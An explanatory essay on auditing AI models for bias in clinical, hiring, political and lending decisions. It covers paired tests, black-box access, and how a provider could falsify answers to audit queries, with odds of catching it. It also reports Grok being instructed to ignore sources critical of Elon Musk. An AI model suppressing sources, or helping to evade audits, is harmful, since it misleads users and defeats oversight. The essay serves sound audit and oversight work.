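A patient's sex or age should often affect medical decisions, so clinicians have to decide case by case which differences are justified. Cyberey and colleagues dropped exam questions where biological sex could affect the answer. Where there is no medical reason for a difference, paired tests work much as they do in lending. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts and different social details. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other patients.

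A hospital also has to test a model with both reassuring and alarming findings, and include cases that already have a risk estimate. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used intensive-care records and found that models reacted more strongly to signs that a patient's breathing was getting worse than to equally strong signs that it was improving. They also found that raising the previous estimate of a patient's risk from 10% to 90%, with the current evidence unchanged, moved the models' new estimates by 26.2 percentage points.

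In hiring, an auditor can remove a required qualification from a CV and check that the candidate's score falls. Roy and colleagues tested four models this way with 210 CVs for 14 jobs, and asked 15 experts to check that the stronger CVs really were stronger. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When the models compared two candidates, their choice depended on which one came first, so an auditor should run every comparison in both orders. An auditor can also test the model on equally qualified candidates. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) counts it as an error if a model picks one of them instead of declining to choose.

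Political questions rarely have a correct answer to test against. Anthropic uses paired prompts, which ask for help on the same topic from opposing political sides, and checks whether the answers are equally good. But the company concedes, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Suppressed facts are easier to test for. An auditor can place a reliable source among a chatbot's search results and check whether the answer uses it. This would have directly tested for the instruction that made Grok ignore sources critical of Elon Musk. The evaluation in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* leaves out web search, so it would miss such suppression.

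### Without internal access

Many auditors will never see a model's activations. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders can often only send questions to a leading model and read its answers, and the developer decides whether to allow even that.

Auditors without access to a model's internals can still measure a gap between groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained thousands of small models and tested how well simulated auditors could assess them with different resources. More queries and computing power improved estimates of the gap much more than access to the models' internals did. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

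Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could catch a dishonest company that returned the model's answer to a different input from the one they had sent. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. They did better when they could see the scores behind the answers, and better still with access to the internal layers. The models were far simpler than language models, so the exact figures may not carry over.

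A company that knows which queries come from the auditor can hide a small gap between groups by falsifying very few answers. Suppose the auditor sends 200 applications from each of two groups. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so changing two can hide a gap of 1 point, as *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) points out. One defence is to include some queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the auditor knows the answers to 40 of the 400 queries and the company can't tell which, a company that changed 20 answers at random would be caught 88% of the time, but one that changed only two would be caught 19% of the time.

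A test is better if the company can't recognise it. A regulator with the legal power to do so could submit paired applications through the lender's normal website, made to look as if they came from ordinary customers. An evidence-insertion test can also be run this way if the auditor has kept the approved system's answers for comparison. To trace the cause of a change, the auditor would still need the lender's code and intervention records.

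### When to refuse, allow or test again

The auditor and the operator should agree on the acceptable limits before seeing any results, or the operator will be tempted to argue that whatever gap turned up is small enough.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The operator can't say what information should count, or why | Refuse |
| Decisive evidence often fails to change the decision | Refuse |
| Identical cases get different decisions because of a group attribute that shouldn't count | Refuse until the operator fixes it and passes a new test |
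| The served system differs from the tested one and the operator can't explain why | Suspend |
| A bias appears only under steering | Allow, if the operator restricts and records internal edits |
| The auditor saw only outputs, and they were fair | Allow, if a person reviews denials and the auditor can return unannounced |
| The model, prompt, adapter, steering or type of applicant has changed | Test again |

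The invented lender should not have received approval to launch with a gap of 2.6 points. If 10,000 people with the second kind of name applied, about 260 fewer would get loans than if they had the first kind, and the lender could not defend the difference. The evidence-insertion result justifies suspending the served system until the lender can explain that result. Suspension may, however, leave applicants waiting longer or send them back to loan officers with prejudices of their own. During the suspension, the lender could return to the audited version, but only after closing the gap in that version.

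If the fix is a steering edit, approval should depend on testing it under realistic changes. Ding and colleagues tested two steering methods for controlling refusals on four models, and none of the eight combinations met all of their standards. Those standards are strict, and the task wasn't fairness, but a lender shouldn't assume that a fix will still work with a new prompt.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a company can alter its model once an audit is over, so even a clean result can become outdated. Retesting only after declared changes is not enough, because a manager who wants to hide an edit won't declare it. Short, unannounced tests between the full ones would make it riskier to change the model just after the auditor leaves.

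### Sharing the results without helping a misuser

An audit that finds where a model represents gender, and how strongly that representation affects its loan decisions, also identifies the vector, layer and most effective steering strength that a manager would need to bias those decisions.

The public needs to know which groups the model treated differently, by how much, how the auditor tested it and what the operator has to change. The auditor can publish this and share the vector, layers, strengths and exact test cases only with the regulator and a second auditor who can check the work. Cyberey and colleagues have published the code for their method, but not the settings that would work on a particular lender's model.

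The details are hardest to keep from the operator, because its engineers may need them to make the repair. The auditor can share them only with the people doing that work and record who received them. Those records would be useful if a later test showed that the same feature had gained influence. The next audit could reasonably start with the features named in the previous one.
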